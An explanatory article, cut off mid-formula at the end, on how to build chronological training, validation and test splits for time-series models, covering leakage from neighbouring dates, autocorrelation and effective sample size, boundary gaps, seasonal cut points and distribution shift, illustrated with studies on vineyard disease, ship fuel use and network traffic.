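# Chronological Training, Validation and Stress-Test Splits for Time-Series Models

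## What chronological splits are and what they are meant to show

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as hourly electricity demand or daily rainfall. A chronological split is the usual way to check how well a model trained on such data will perform on future dates. It divides the series so that all the training data come before all the data used for scoring. The modeller fits the model to the earlier part and compares its predictions with the measurements in the later part.

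A vineyard in northern Italy provides a small and fairly complete example. In *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series*, Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026) tried to predict periods of mildew risk there from daily temperature, humidity and rain readings for 2020 to 2023. Arvanitis, Graziosi and colleagues (2025) had already published these readings in *Utilizing TabPFN Transformer with IoT Environmental Data for Early Prediction*, and had marked the days when mildew counted as a threat. The marks come from fungicide records, not from inspections of the vines, and can begin up to five days before a spraying. Dimitrovski and colleagues counted a new event whenever a marked day followed at least five unmarked ones. Their models used the latest 30 days of data to predict whether an event would begin three to seven days later.

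The training period was 2020 and 2021. The team used data from those years to fit each model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and to calculate the averages for rescaling the inputs. The year 2022 was the validation period, which a modeller uses to choose settings, features, thresholds or the point at which to stop training. The team used it to decide when to stop training the neural networks and to pick an alarm threshold for each model. They tried 19 cut-offs between 0.05 and 0.95 and kept the one with the best F1 score, a measure that balances false alarms against missed cases. The year 2023 was the test period, a later stretch of dates used for scoring once every choice is final.

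The order matters because when a threshold is chosen for its 2022 score, that score tends to overstate how well the threshold will perform on new data. The 2023 score would have the same problem if someone saw it, changed a setting and scored the model again, because 2023 would then be a second validation period. Dimitrovski and colleagues tried other window lengths and horizons on 2023, but they present those runs as after-the-fact checks and did not use them to retune the main models.

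Most of the measured skill came from the time of year. There were eight events in the test year, and two types of neural network that received only the date each caught seven. With only weather, the same two types caught four and five on average, and the one that averaged four varied greatly between training runs. The team also scored a simple baseline forecast on the same dates. It used a table of how often an event had been imminent in each calendar month of 2020 and 2021, and it caught six.

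That result shows a limit of chronological splits. They are largely meant to catch models that memorise patterns tied to particular dates, which do not recur, instead of learning relationships that last. The spraying season does recur, so a model that merely tracks it will pass, and this became clear only from the comparison with the baseline. There were also only eight events. Dimitrovski and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 53% to 98% for seven out of eight and 41% to 93% for six, so the networks' lead over the monthly table may well be luck.

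Readers need to know which dates were in each set to judge such a test. Arvanitis and colleagues reported 97% accuracy for downy mildew on the simpler task of classifying each day. They describe an 80/20 split with 326 test days, but also say they reserved 2023 and 2024 for testing and validation. Readers cannot tell from this which days the 326 were, so they cannot tell whether the model achieved 97% accuracy on an unseen season.

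### Neighbouring days and the moment of forecasting

Most time series have autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. For example, a humid day usually follows another humid day. In the vineyard, 2023 had 60 marked days, but they fell into those same eight events, so a modeller who counts 60 successes has counted the same few events repeatedly. Overlapping inputs add to the problem because two 30-day histories that end on consecutive days share 29 days.

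A formula that Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, uses puts a size on this. Suppose a model's daily errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation $\rho(d)$ between days that lie $d$ apart, and suppose neither changes over time. The variance of the average error over $n$ days is then roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl(1 + 2\sum_{d \ge 1}\rho(d)\Bigr).$$

The bracket equals 1 when days are independent. It rises to 19 when the correlation is 0.9 between adjacent days, 0.81 between days two apart, and so on. A full year of daily scores then gives an estimate of the average about as precise as 19 independent days would.

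Autocorrelation also makes a random split risky. A random split assigns observations to training and test sets regardless of date, so 10 June can land in the test set while 9 and 11 June are in the training set. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) describes this effect in power-grid sensor data, where shuffling puts near-copies of a test window among the training examples. This is a form of leakage, in which the model receives information during development that it would not have when used. Li obtained apparent skill from pure noise by shuffling. In a chronological split, training and scoring data meet only at the boundary between them. Modellers often discard a stretch of data there, called a gap, so that neighbouring observations cannot carry information across.

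*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage relative to when the forecast has to be issued. That moment is the forecast origin, and only data available by then may be used. The horizon is how far after the origin the predicted value lies. If the grower wants a warning on 1 June about 4 to 8 June, the origin is 1 June and the horizon is three to seven days. The restriction also applies to the training answers. For example, nobody knows until 4 June whether an event began within seven days of 28 May. Li writes the rule as $s + H \le t$, which means that a training example from time $s$ is usable at time $t$ only if its answer, which takes $H$ steps to arrive, is already in. With $H$ at seven days, a model that the grower refits on 1 June can learn only from examples up to 25 May.

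A series is stationary if its statistical properties, such as its average, spread and autocorrelation, do not change over time. Raw temperatures are not stationary over a year, though one July may resemble another. In *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, Schnaubelt (2019) argues that the realistic assumption for real data is a slowly evolving process. Such a process leads to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. Sensor drift, a gradual change in an instrument's reading for the same true quantity, can also cause distribution shift, even if the world has not changed. For example, a humidity sensor's readings for the same air might rise by a point a year.

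### What "it generalises" can mean

In ordinary machine learning, to generalise is to do well on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. With $D$ for the training data, $\hat f$ for the fitted model and $\ell$ for the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), the generalisation error is

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\ell(Y, \hat f(X)) \mid D\,\bigr],$$

the average loss over new pairs of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$. Schnaubelt points out that this definition assumes independent draws from one distribution, which a time series does not provide, and he replaces it with the expected error on future data that nobody has observed yet. But "future data" is still vague. The next season may resemble the last few or it may not, and $\hat f$ may stay as it is or give way to a new fit every winter. People who report that a model "generalises beyond its training period" can mean any of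 three things, and they need different evidence for each.

The most modest is the next-period claim that the frozen model, with its parameters and settings unchanged, works in the following period under similar conditions. A hold-out tests this claim directly by scoring the model on one block of data, here the last, that was kept out of training. The vineyard study uses a hold-out, and its 2023 score is evidence about a season like 2023 at the same site. The strength of that evidence depends on how many independent events the season held and on whether the conditions really were similar, which one has to check in the weather records because it can't be determined from the score alone.

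A changed-conditions claim is the stronger claim that the same frozen model also works under different conditions, such as a drought. An ordinary test year provides almost no evidence for it. Testing it requires a stress-test period, which is a test period chosen, or known, to differ in its conditions from the training period. Li gives a short proof of why this is necessary. Li considers two possible worlds that agree on every date in the test but in which the model's error differs by $\Delta$ on all other dates. The test covers a share $\beta$ of the record. The test scores are the same in both worlds, so any estimate of the error over the whole record that is based on them is off by at least $(1-\beta)\Delta/2$ in at least one world. If the test covers a quarter of the record and the error rates differ by 20 percentage points elsewhere, that is 7.5 points, and collecting finer data within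 the tested quarter does not reduce it.

The retraining claim concerns a procedure rather than a single model. Many models are refitted regularly, and a grower who refits each winter with the season just ended cares whether that routine keeps producing good models. Rolling-origin evaluation can test this by repeating a chronological test with the forecast origin moved forward each time, provided the model is retrained at each step. The grower would train on 2020 and 2021, tune on 2022, score on 2023, then move every period forward a year and repeat. Li describes such a run as a rehearsal of deployment that includes the tuning. Rolling-origin evaluation can also be run without retraining, but it then shows how one frozen model's performance changes over time.

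Either of these claims can be true while the other is false. Yearly refits can keep a routine's scores high even if each model goes stale within months, so a good record for the routine doesn't show that one model can be installed and left alone. Nor does a frozen model's failure in its third year count against a routine that would have replaced it after the first. The vineyard split is a single trial of "train on two years, tune on one, use in the next", so as evidence for the retraining claim it has a sample size of one.

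### Origins and objections

Schnaubelt credits Larson, in 1931, with first noting that a model's error on its own training data is likely to be too optimistic. Several fields then developed tests on later data more or less separately. In statistics, Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed the prequential approach, named from "predictive" and "sequential". Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, describe it as turning any method of inference into a forecaster and judging it by the success of its successive one-step-ahead forecasts. This approach assesses a whole forecasting system, so it is a forerunner of the retraining claim. In hydrology, modellers calibrate a model on one part of a river's flow record and check it on another. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, already called this split-sample test "routine".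 He proposed extending it to match the model's intended use as closely as possible, including use under a changed climate, and warned that even complete success is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. Business and economic forecasters used out-of-sample tests, which use data that played no part in the fitting. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, complained that researchers had never formally analysed how to run these tests, which made studies hard to replicate and compare. For a single series, he recommended rolling origins, refitting and more than one test period.

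Practitioners who favour a chronological split mostly do so because it imitates real use, where a forecaster has data from the past but not the future. Dimitrovski and colleagues justify their split this way. Dawid, in *Prequential Analysis*, adds a subtler reason. In ordinary cross-validation, each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, so two observations can each contribute to the other's forecast. A strictly forward test prevents this.

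Critics object that a single test period may be unrepresentative. An unusually easy or hard year gives a misleading score, and with only one hold-out, nobody can tell. Blocked cross-validation avoids relying on one period by testing on each of several contiguous blocks, using a model trained on all the others, including later ones. Researchers disagree about when its estimates are more accurate. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, thinks that economists rely too heavily on out-of-sample tests to compare models, and he finds full-sample methods simpler and more compelling for that purpose.

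The other complaint is that the split withholds the most recent data from training, which are often the most like the period in which the model will run. Shen, Tolson and Mai (2022), in *Time to Update the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, compared 50 ways of dividing the record for two river-flow models in 463 American catchments, and tested the resulting models on separate periods. Calibrating on older data and validating on newer data did worse in every analysis. The most robust choice was to calibrate on the full record and skip validation. Bierkens (2022), an editor of the journal that published the study, found it convincing but wanted the result tested with other types of model.

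## How a later test period exposes memorised patterns

A random split inflates a model's score because the model trains on dates next to the ones it is tested on. A later test period removes this advantage, but it also includes any changes in the data since training. These two effects need different remedies, and a single test score doesn't separate them.

### How a model can score well on noise

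Li isolated the effect of neighbours in an experiment on random data. Each run used 3,000 independent random numbers from a normal distribution to represent the returns on a share. The label (the value to predict) at each step was the sum of the next 20 numbers. The inputs were four moving averages of past numbers, whose weights halved every 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps respectively. Past numbers carry no information about the next 20, so the true skill of any model is zero.

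The model was a nearest-neighbour rule. For each test step, it found the training step with the most similar four averages and used that step's label as its prediction. Li measured skill as the correlation between predicted and actual labels, averaged over eight runs.

The apparent skill arises partly because the inputs change slowly. If a moving average's weights halve every $h$ steps, its correlation with its own value $d$ steps later is $2^{-d/h}$. From one step to the next, the correlation is 0.87 for the fastest of the four averages and 0.98 for the slowest. The training step that most resembles step 100 is therefore often step 99 or 101.

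The labels of those steps are also nearly the same. The label at step 100 is the sum of numbers 101 to 120, and the label at step 101 is the sum of numbers 102 to 121, so they share 19 of their 20 terms. For labels that sum $H$ numbers, the correlation at a distance of $d$ steps is

$$\operatorname{corr}(Y_t, Y_{t+d}) = \frac{\max(H-d,\,0)}{H}.$$

With $H = 20$ it is 0.95 at one step, 0.5 at ten and zero from 20 onwards.

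Finally, the model is flexible enough to memorise every training label. When it predicts step 100 by returning the label of step 101, the prediction is nearly right, even though the averages are unrelated to the labels. The match between those two dates will not help it predict new ones.

Shuffled five-fold cross-validation makes such matches available for almost every step. It tests each random fifth of the data on a model trained on the rest, so at least one of a step's two immediate neighbours is in the training data about 96% of the time. Li's model reached a correlation of 0.318 this way. The correlation stayed well below 0.95 because the closest match in the inputs is often elsewhere in the series.

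### Distance removes this leak, and order does not matter to it

Li then deleted all training steps within a given distance of each test step, on both sides. The correlation was 0.340 with only the test step itself deleted. It fell to 0.134 when the deletion reached 2 steps, 0.071 at 4 and 0.023 at 8, and was about zero at 16 and beyond.

The same model on the same noise gave these results under the usual ways of dividing a series:

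| Division of the data | Reported correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled five-fold | +0.318 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous five-fold | +0.004 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous five-fold with a 20-step gap | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Rolling-origin evaluation with a 20-step gap | +0.017 | 0.015 |
| Hold-out on the last 20%, with a 20-step gap | +0.044 | 0.028 |

Contiguous five-fold is blocked cross-validation with five blocks. It breaks chronological order as much as shuffling does, since the model that predicts the first block trains entirely on later data. But the false skill almost disappears, because only about 150 of the 3,000 steps are close enough to a block boundary to share part of their label with a training step.

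The hold-out has the highest result of the four unshuffled splits, but this isn't evidence of a leak. It has only 600 scored steps, and its result is about 1.6 standard errors from zero, which happens fairly often by chance.

Li also proves a general bound. Suppose the loss at a test point never exceeds $M$ in size. Let $\delta$ be the distance to the nearest later training point, and let $\beta(\delta)$ measure how strongly the series up to one moment depends on the series from $\delta$ steps later. The later training data can then shift the expected loss by at most

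$$2M\,\beta(\delta).$$

The bound does not include the amount of later training data. If the dependence fades exponentially, as $Ce^{-\delta/\tau}$, every extra $\tau$ steps of distance shrinks the bound by a factor of about 2.7. A similar term covers earlier training data, so in a stationary series, training data from long after the test period is as harmless as data from long before it. Contiguous blocks with gaps between them are then enough.

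Chronological order becomes necessary when conditions change. Suppose that households in a city switch to electric heating from 2021 onwards, and a modeller trains a model on data from 2018 to 2020 and 2022 to 2023, then tests it on 2021. The training data include how demand responds to cold weather once electric heating is common, which was not available to a model in use at the start of 2021. Widening the gap around 2021 does not help as long as any later years stay in the training data. Li points out that this problem can exist even when observations are completely independent, in which case $\beta(\delta)$ is zero and no information leaks from neighbouring observations.

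### How large the effect is in real records

Measurements from a ship show how severe the effect can be. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, predicted the fuel use of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from 3.88 million records taken at one-second intervals. They scored models by $R^2$, the share of variance explained. Always predicting the average of the test data gives an $R^2$ of zero, and worse predictions give a negative value.

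On a random split, two ensembles of decision trees, random forest and XGBoost, scored 0.99 and 0.98. When the team trained them on the first 80% of the same records and tested them on the last 20%, their scores fell to −0.36 and −0.10. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Choosing the model with the best random-split score would have meant choosing random forest, which did worst on the later records. Repeating the random split ten times did not reveal the problem, because the results hardly varied.

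These two scores alone are not enough to separate the effect of losing neighbours from that of new conditions at the end of the record. The study's five-fold results on contiguous blocks give a partial answer. XGBoost's root-mean-square error was 23 litres per hour on the random split, 72 on contiguous blocks and 169 on the last 20%. The model tested on contiguous blocks was tuned and had an additional speed sensor, both of which should have lowered its error. So losing neighbours probably more than tripled the error, while the further rise to 169 overstates the effect of moving to a later period.

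The icebreaker study also provides some evidence that time order matters when choosing settings. Chittamuru and colleagues tuned XGBoost in several ways and scored each version on the same final hold-out. The $R^2$ was −0.004 when settings were chosen on contiguous blocks, where most models had trained on later data, and 0.688 when they were chosen on tests that always ran forward in time. This is suggestive at best, because there was only one hold-out and XGBoost without the additional sensor was the most sensitive case in the study.

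*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) confirmed on ordinary tabular data that flexible models gain most from near-copies. Roth copied test rows into the training data of six kinds of model. At 10% duplication, the standardised gain was 0.37 for naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, and 1.11 for a decision tree. The decision tree gained the most, followed by nearest neighbour.

Many effects are much smaller than the icebreaker's. On 14 datasets with real timestamps, Roth found that ignoring time raised the AUC by 0.023 on average. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The effect was near zero on exchange-rate data that served as a control. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), cutting a series into overlapping input windows before dividing it into ten folds lowered the error of one LSTM, a neural network that processes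 sequences, from 1.73 to 1.65, or about 5%.

A rigid model may not score visibly better on a random split than on a later test period. The Stanford course chapter *Backtesting and Time Series Validation* uses a linear regression to predict the next day's air quality in Los Angeles. The regression's $R^2$ was 0.664 on a random split and 0.686 when trained on 2021 and 2022 and tested on 2023, but its average absolute error rose from 15.4 to 16.4 index points. The two measures can disagree because $R^2$ compares squared errors with the spread of the test data, which differs between test sets. A baseline that repeated the previous day's value had an average error of 16.1 in 2023, so by that measure the regression offered no improvement.

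A model can also gain false skill from examples that are related by something other than date. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes models that predict which lines of software programmers will soon remove. The models were scored by concordance, the share of pairs that a model ranks in the right order. Concordance was 0.83 when the split kept each file's lines together, and about 0.75 when it kept together all lines added in one commit, a set of changes that a programmer saves at once. Testing forward in time gave 0.72. Most of the false skill therefore came from lines that were added together and tended to survive or be removed together. The remaining difference of 0.03 is hard to interpret, because the forward score ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across five cutoff dates.

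### Separating memorisation from change

The same approach works for an ordinary time series. The modeller scores one type of model, with fixed settings, on four test sets: shuffled dates inside the training era, contiguous blocks inside that era, the next period, and a more distant period. Each run should use the same amount of training data, since a model trained on the whole era would otherwise have an advantage over models trained on four-fifths of it. The modeller also scores a baseline on the same dates.

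In this invented example, a water company forecasts a town's demand a week ahead. Its baseline forecast is the most recent known daily demand. Errors are in percent.

| Dates used for scoring | Model error | Baseline error | Model error ÷ baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, inside the training era | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.50 |
| Contiguous blocks, inside the training era | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0.75 |
| Next period | 6.6 | 8.2 | 0.80 |
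| Distant period | 9.0 | 12.5 | 0.72 |

The baseline's error is the same for shuffled dates and contiguous blocks because the baseline isn't trained and both methods score every date in the era. The model's error is 50% higher on contiguous blocks, even though the dates are equally hard. This suggests that much of the model's apparent advantage on shuffled dates came from leakage, because it had seen the days on either side during training.

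The model's error rises by 10% from the contiguous blocks to the next period, while the baseline's rises by 2.5%. The next period was slightly harder to predict, but the model's larger increase points to ageing, meaning that some relationships the model learned no longer hold as well as they did. The change is small and could be due to chance, since it comes from a single next period.

In the distant period the model's error rises to 9.0%, but the baseline's rises further, to 12.5%. Demand was harder to predict in those months, and the model did no worse relative to the baseline than before, though looking only at its error would make this seem like a collapse. If the company needs errors below 7% to run its pumps safely, the model still fails in this period, however badly the baseline does.

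The shuffled score is useful only for diagnosis, and nobody should tune a model on it. Li notes that choosing the best of many settings on leaky scores favours the setting that gains most from the leak, so tuning makes the problem worse.

### What the four scores leave open

When conditions vary within the training era, switching from shuffled dates to contiguous blocks can raise the error even if there was no leak. If one block contains the only severe winter, the model that predicts it was trained without any such weather. Repeating Li's deletions on the real series helps to distinguish this problem from a leak. The modeller keeps the scattered test dates and removes training data within one day of each, then two, four, eight and so on. An error that climbs quickly and then levels off suggests a leak from neighbouring dates. If the error starts to climb only once whole weeks or months are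 missing, the more likely cause is a lack of training examples from those conditions. The distance at which a leak fades also helps the modeller choose the size of the gap.

The company cannot tell from the four scores what caused the ageing. Customers may have changed their habits, a flow meter may have drifted, or the next period may have been an unusual year.

The baseline can also distort the comparison. A baseline that repeats the latest known value does badly when demand swings from week to week, so a model can look good by comparison in a volatile period even if it has become less accurate since training. A second baseline, such as the average for the time of year, helps guard against this. A pattern that recurs every year, like the vineyard's spraying season, still passes all four tests.

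### Scoring by distance in time

With a long record, a modeller can build a grid of scores across many training and test periods instead of testing only on the next period and a distant one. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, did this for three dated collections: American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews, and the titles and abstracts of scientific papers. These are not strictly time series, but the method carries over. Holzinger and Colletti cut each collection into slices, trained a model on everything up to slice $i$ and scored it on every slice $j$, giving a score $M_{ij}$ for each pair. For slices inside the training era, they used examples held back from training.

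When the task was to tell men from women in portraits, the two larger convolutional networks (image models that detect local patterns) scored about 93% on the slice where their training ended and about 14 points lower on later slices. The smallest plain network lost only 7 points, but it started at 69%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that work best within an era, such as details of hair and clothing, are often the first to lose their meaning. Their models for sorting scientific papers mostly lost only about 3 points.

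A model whose performance falls steeply can still be the better choice. The convolutional networks averaged about 79% on later portraits, against 62% for the plain network. Ranking the models by how little they declined would have favoured the plain network, even though it was worse in both periods.

Later slices are not always harder either. The largest convolutional network scored 97% on 1944 when trained up to that year and 80% on the years after. Trained up to 1978, it scored 86% on 1978 and 91% on the years after. To keep the difficulty of particular years from dominating, Holzinger and Colletti average over all training cutoffs at each distance $\ell$:

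$$F(\ell) = \operatorname{mean}_i \, M_{i,\,i+\ell}.$$

Averaging over cutoffs works well for short distances, but few cutoffs are left to average at long ones. The portraits have 104 yearly slices, so a distance of 100 slices is possible only for the first four cutoffs, and the models for those cutoffs had very little training data. The models trained only on 1905 were already close to chance on 1905 itself. The curves therefore fall towards chance at long distances partly because the early models are poor and partly because time has passed.

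*AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier benchmark, uses ten years of network traffic from decoy computers at Kyoto University. The models learned what normal traffic looked like in 2006 to 2010, then had to flag attacks in other data from those years and in two later sets, "near" (2011 to 2013) and "far" (2014 and 2015). The table gives AUC in percent for three of the eleven models, where 50 is chance.

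| Model | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 86 | 75 | 27 |
| Local outlier factor | 92 | 79 | 35 |
| BERT (a transformer network) | 85 | 86 | 28 |

Scores far below 50 mean that the models rated attacks as more normal than the normal traffic. Dragoi and colleagues found that attacks in 2014 and 2015 resembled the normal traffic of the training years. They trace part of the collapse to a jump in DNS traffic (lookups of internet addresses) from 4% of the total in 2013 to 37% in 2014. The yearly scores fit that explanation better than steady ageing, because BERT's score fell from 82 in 2013 to 22 in 2014 but partly recovered to 37 in 2015.

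The benchmark has no contiguous-block score. Its test data for 2006 to 2010 are sampled from the same years as the training data, so a fall in score between that set and the near set could reflect the loss of training records close in time to the test records, as well as changes in traffic. BERT shows no such fall, but this does not rule out either effect, because it happened to detect attacks poorly in parts of the training years.

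Other things often change along with the date. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to locate a person in a disused silver mine from a smartphone's magnetic readings, and tested them unchanged 34 months later. In 95% of 299 repeated trainings, precision in the later test was at least 0.39, about 16 times the chance level. But the later test also used a new phone and a person whose recordings had not been in the training data, and the team had to reconstruct the position markers. The result is good evidence that the models still worked under these combined changes, but the drop in performance can't be attributed to time alone. To learn more about the causes, the team also ran tests within the original campaigns, with no gap of years. The random split overstated performance by 0.14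 compared with tests on new devices and by 0.41 compared with tests on new people.

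## Setting the dates, the gaps and the preprocessing

What you can learn from a chronological split depends mostly on choices made before training. It helps to decide, in this order, how people will use the model, where to split the data, how wide to make the gaps, which data to use for fitting the preprocessing, and what to keep fixed during scoring.

### Write down how the model will be used

The modeller first notes when users need each forecast, which inputs will have arrived by then, how far ahead the forecast reaches, and how often the model will be retrained. The test should reproduce those conditions.

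Shen, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive-Sensorless Monitoring of Shipping Containers*, used 3.48 million readings from 40,677 shipments to train and test a model of the temperature and humidity inside containers. Commercial systems of this kind predict continuously but retrain rarely, so the team ran 16 monthly tests, from January 2021 to April 2022. For each test, they trained on all earlier readings from journey legs that the container had completed before the cut-off. Containers at sea often transmit late, and a reading from 28 November may not arrive until mid-December, so without this condition a model could train on readings that had not yet arrived. It could also train on the first half of a voyage and be tested on the second. The condition leaves long voyages out of the last weeks of training data, because they are still under way, but a model in real use would have the same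 shortage.

The retraining schedule matters because models can lose accuracy quickly. In *CESNET-TimeSeries 26*, Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2026) studied traffic on the network that connects Czech universities and research institutions. They trained a seasonal model on one year of data and ran it for 20 months without retraining. Its median error on 40 series rose from 25.5% to 123.9%, on a scale with a maximum of 200%. The same type of model, refitted every 30 days, stayed near 29.5%. They recommend retraining this type of model every two to three months. A team that plans to retrain that often would learn little from testing a model left unchanged for two years.

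The inputs need the same care, because some may not be available when a forecast is made. In *HopFormer*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting model that uses outside information such as prices and weather. Their shop data listed promotions for every date, but a file compiled afterwards does not prove that the promotions were known in advance, so they withheld future promotions from the model. They also removed the stock column from a synthetic sales dataset because it showed what remained after the day's sales, which partly revealed the answer. On another synthetic dataset, they deliberately supplied the true future weather. The model made its largest gain there, with 71% less error than the same pretrained network without the component that uses outside information. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true future weather would not be available in live forecasting.

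### Cut at whole seasonal cycles

Suppose the water company from the earlier example has daily demand data from 1 January 2016 to 31 December 2025. At each origin, its model takes the latest 28 days and forecasts the next 7 days. The modeller trains on data to the end of 2021, validates on 2022 and 2023, and tests on 2024 and 2025.

A percentage split can give the validation and test periods different mixes of seasons. Dividing these 3,653 days 70/15/15 makes validation run from 1 January 2023 to 1 July 2024 and the test from 2 July 2024 to 31 December 2025. The validation period has two springs and one autumn, while the test period has one spring and two autumns. If demand is harder to predict in autumn, the model will seem to get worse between validation and test even if nothing has changed.

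In an otherwise careful study of electricity prices, Zhang and colleagues chose settings using data from 4 to 31 December 2015, then tested on all of 2016. Four weeks that include Christmas are a weak basis for choosing settings that must also work in July.

How many cycles the record needs depends on what the model must learn. Koumar and colleagues tested 28-day forecasts for one university-like institution, with and without a term for the time of year. The term made forecasts worse when the training data covered less than a year, and began to help once they covered one complete cycle. They scored the forecasts by MASE, the model's average error divided by that of a simple repeating forecast on the training data. The median was 1.37 after 40 weeks of training and 0.87 after two years with the annual term. Two years without the term gave 1.39, so the longer record helped only when the model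 could represent the annual pattern.

You need at least two annual cycles of data to tell an annual effect from an anomaly. In a record with a single Christmas, the holiday drop in traffic looks much like a fault. Koumar and colleagues predicted each year from the others and measured how far the traffic departed from that prediction, in units similar to standard deviations. Traffic at Christmas and in summer departed by only 0.5 to 1.2, compared with 3.0 during a partial failure of the monitoring equipment.

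Holding out a complete year for testing requires a third annual cycle. The team trained on three academic years and forecast the fourth, using a smaller part of the network that had 4.5 years of data. The annual term cut the error for the number of connections from 60.7% to 53.2%, but barely changed it for the volume of data (81.5% without the term, 81.6% with it). Even with enough cycles to learn an annual pattern, the data may not contain a useful one.

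For their main dataset, Koumar and colleagues recommend training on two full years, to 8 October 2025, and testing on the rest. The data end on 30 June 2026, so the test period doesn't include the summer recess, when traffic falls the most. Using a common split makes studies comparable, but a good score on this one is not evidence that a model can forecast summer traffic.

### How long the test period must be

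A whole year can still be too short for a precise score. If $\rho$ is the correlation between one day's error and the next, $n$ days carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent days. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses this standard approximation to compare series fairly: 18,000 points at a correlation of 0.8 are worth about as much as 3,000 at 0.2.

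| Correlation between neighbouring days' errors | Independent days in one year | Days needed for 100 independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 365 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 122 | 300 |
| 0.8 | 41 | 900 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1,900 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 3,900 |

Suppose the water company's daily errors average 6.6%, with a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.9. After one test year, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 5.2% to 8.0%. After two years, it runs from about 5.6% to 7.6%. If the pumps need errors below 7%, neither test is enough to show whether the average meets that limit, because both intervals include 7%.

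The formula uses the correlation of the model's errors, which can be much lower than that of the series itself. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) examined 61 weather forecasts at a lead of 35 days. The correlation between successive errors was only 0.08, so the 61 forecasts were equivalent to about 52 independent ones.

The formula also assumes that the correlation fades by the same proportion each day, which is often untrue of errors in daily forecasts for a week ahead. If a heatwave begins unexpectedly on Wednesday, the forecasts from Monday and Tuesday both miss it, and errors can stay correlated for six days for this reason alone. The modeller can instead divide $n$ by $1 + 2\sum_{d \ge 1}\rho(d)$, from Li's variance formula, which includes the correlation at every distance. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment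 of Convergence* (2025), on fluid simulations, also multiplies each $\rho(d)$ by $1 - d/n$, so that long distances count for less.

In practice, the sum has to stop where the estimated correlations can no longer be distinguished from noise. If it includes all distances in a single sample, the estimates cancel and leave the factor almost zero, so dividing by it gives an implausibly large number.

To test whether a model beats a baseline, the modeller should apply the formula to the daily difference between their errors. *ForeComp* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, warns that standard significance tests are least reliable when the test period is short relative to how long these differences stay correlated. They can stay correlated for much longer than the forecast horizon.

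The validation period needs to be long enough too. Li notes that the best of $N$ settings can look better than it is by up to about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard errors. With 19 settings and a standard error of 0.7 points, that is 1.7 points. The real inflation is usually smaller, because similar settings tend to do well or badly together. But every day used for validation or testing can't be used for training. Complex models usually gain more from additional data, so Li expects comparisons on short training periods to favour simple models.

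### The gap at each boundary

When forecasts cover days 1 to 7, the modeller has to assign origins as well as dates to each period. An origin of 27 December 2021 has targets from 28 December to 3 January, so training on it would give the model three values it later has to predict in validation. The last training origin is therefore 24 December, whose targets end on 31 December. The first validation origin is 31 December, whose targets begin on 1 January. The six origins from 25 to 30 December have targets in both years, so the modeller drops them. The same happens at the end of 2023.

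| Period | Target dates | First origin | Last origin | Number of origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 29 Jan 2016 to 31 Dec 2021 | 28 Jan 2016 | 24 Dec 2021 | 2,158 |
| Validation | 1 Jan 2022 to 31 Dec 2023 | 31 Dec 2021 | 24 Dec 2023 | 724 |
| Test | 1 Jan 2024 to 31 Dec 2025 | 31 Dec 2023 | 24 Dec 2025 | 725 |

Validation inputs can overlap the training period. The first validation origin uses demand from 4 to 31 December 2021, which the company would already have had on 31 December. Banning this overlap would delay the first validation origin until 28 January and needlessly leave most of January untested. Training targets, however, can't extend into the validation period, because on 31 December nobody knew the demand for 1 January.

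The modeller should split the series before building the windows of inputs and targets. Building the windows first and then dividing them leaves in windows that span the split. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* found that this mistake inflates scores more when input windows are short and lags are long.

Zhang and colleagues kept the target dates of their training, validation and test periods separate in this way, but let forecasts overlap within each period. For their 100 shops, they issued a 48-day forecast every seven days, which gave 46 test origins in a year. Only seven 48-day forecasts fit in that year without overlapping, so the 46 scores are far from independent.

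### When a wider gap is needed

Some outcomes take much longer than a week to observe. If a bank predicts whether borrowers will default within a year, a model that goes into use on 31 December 2021 can learn only from loans made by 31 December 2020. Reporting delays lengthen the wait. If the water company's meter readings arrive three days late, its last training origin moves from 24 to 21 December, and the inputs at every origin must also end three days earlier.

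Slow autocorrelation is another reason. Li recommends a gap of

$$H + c\,\tau, \qquad c \approx 2 \text{ to } 3,$$

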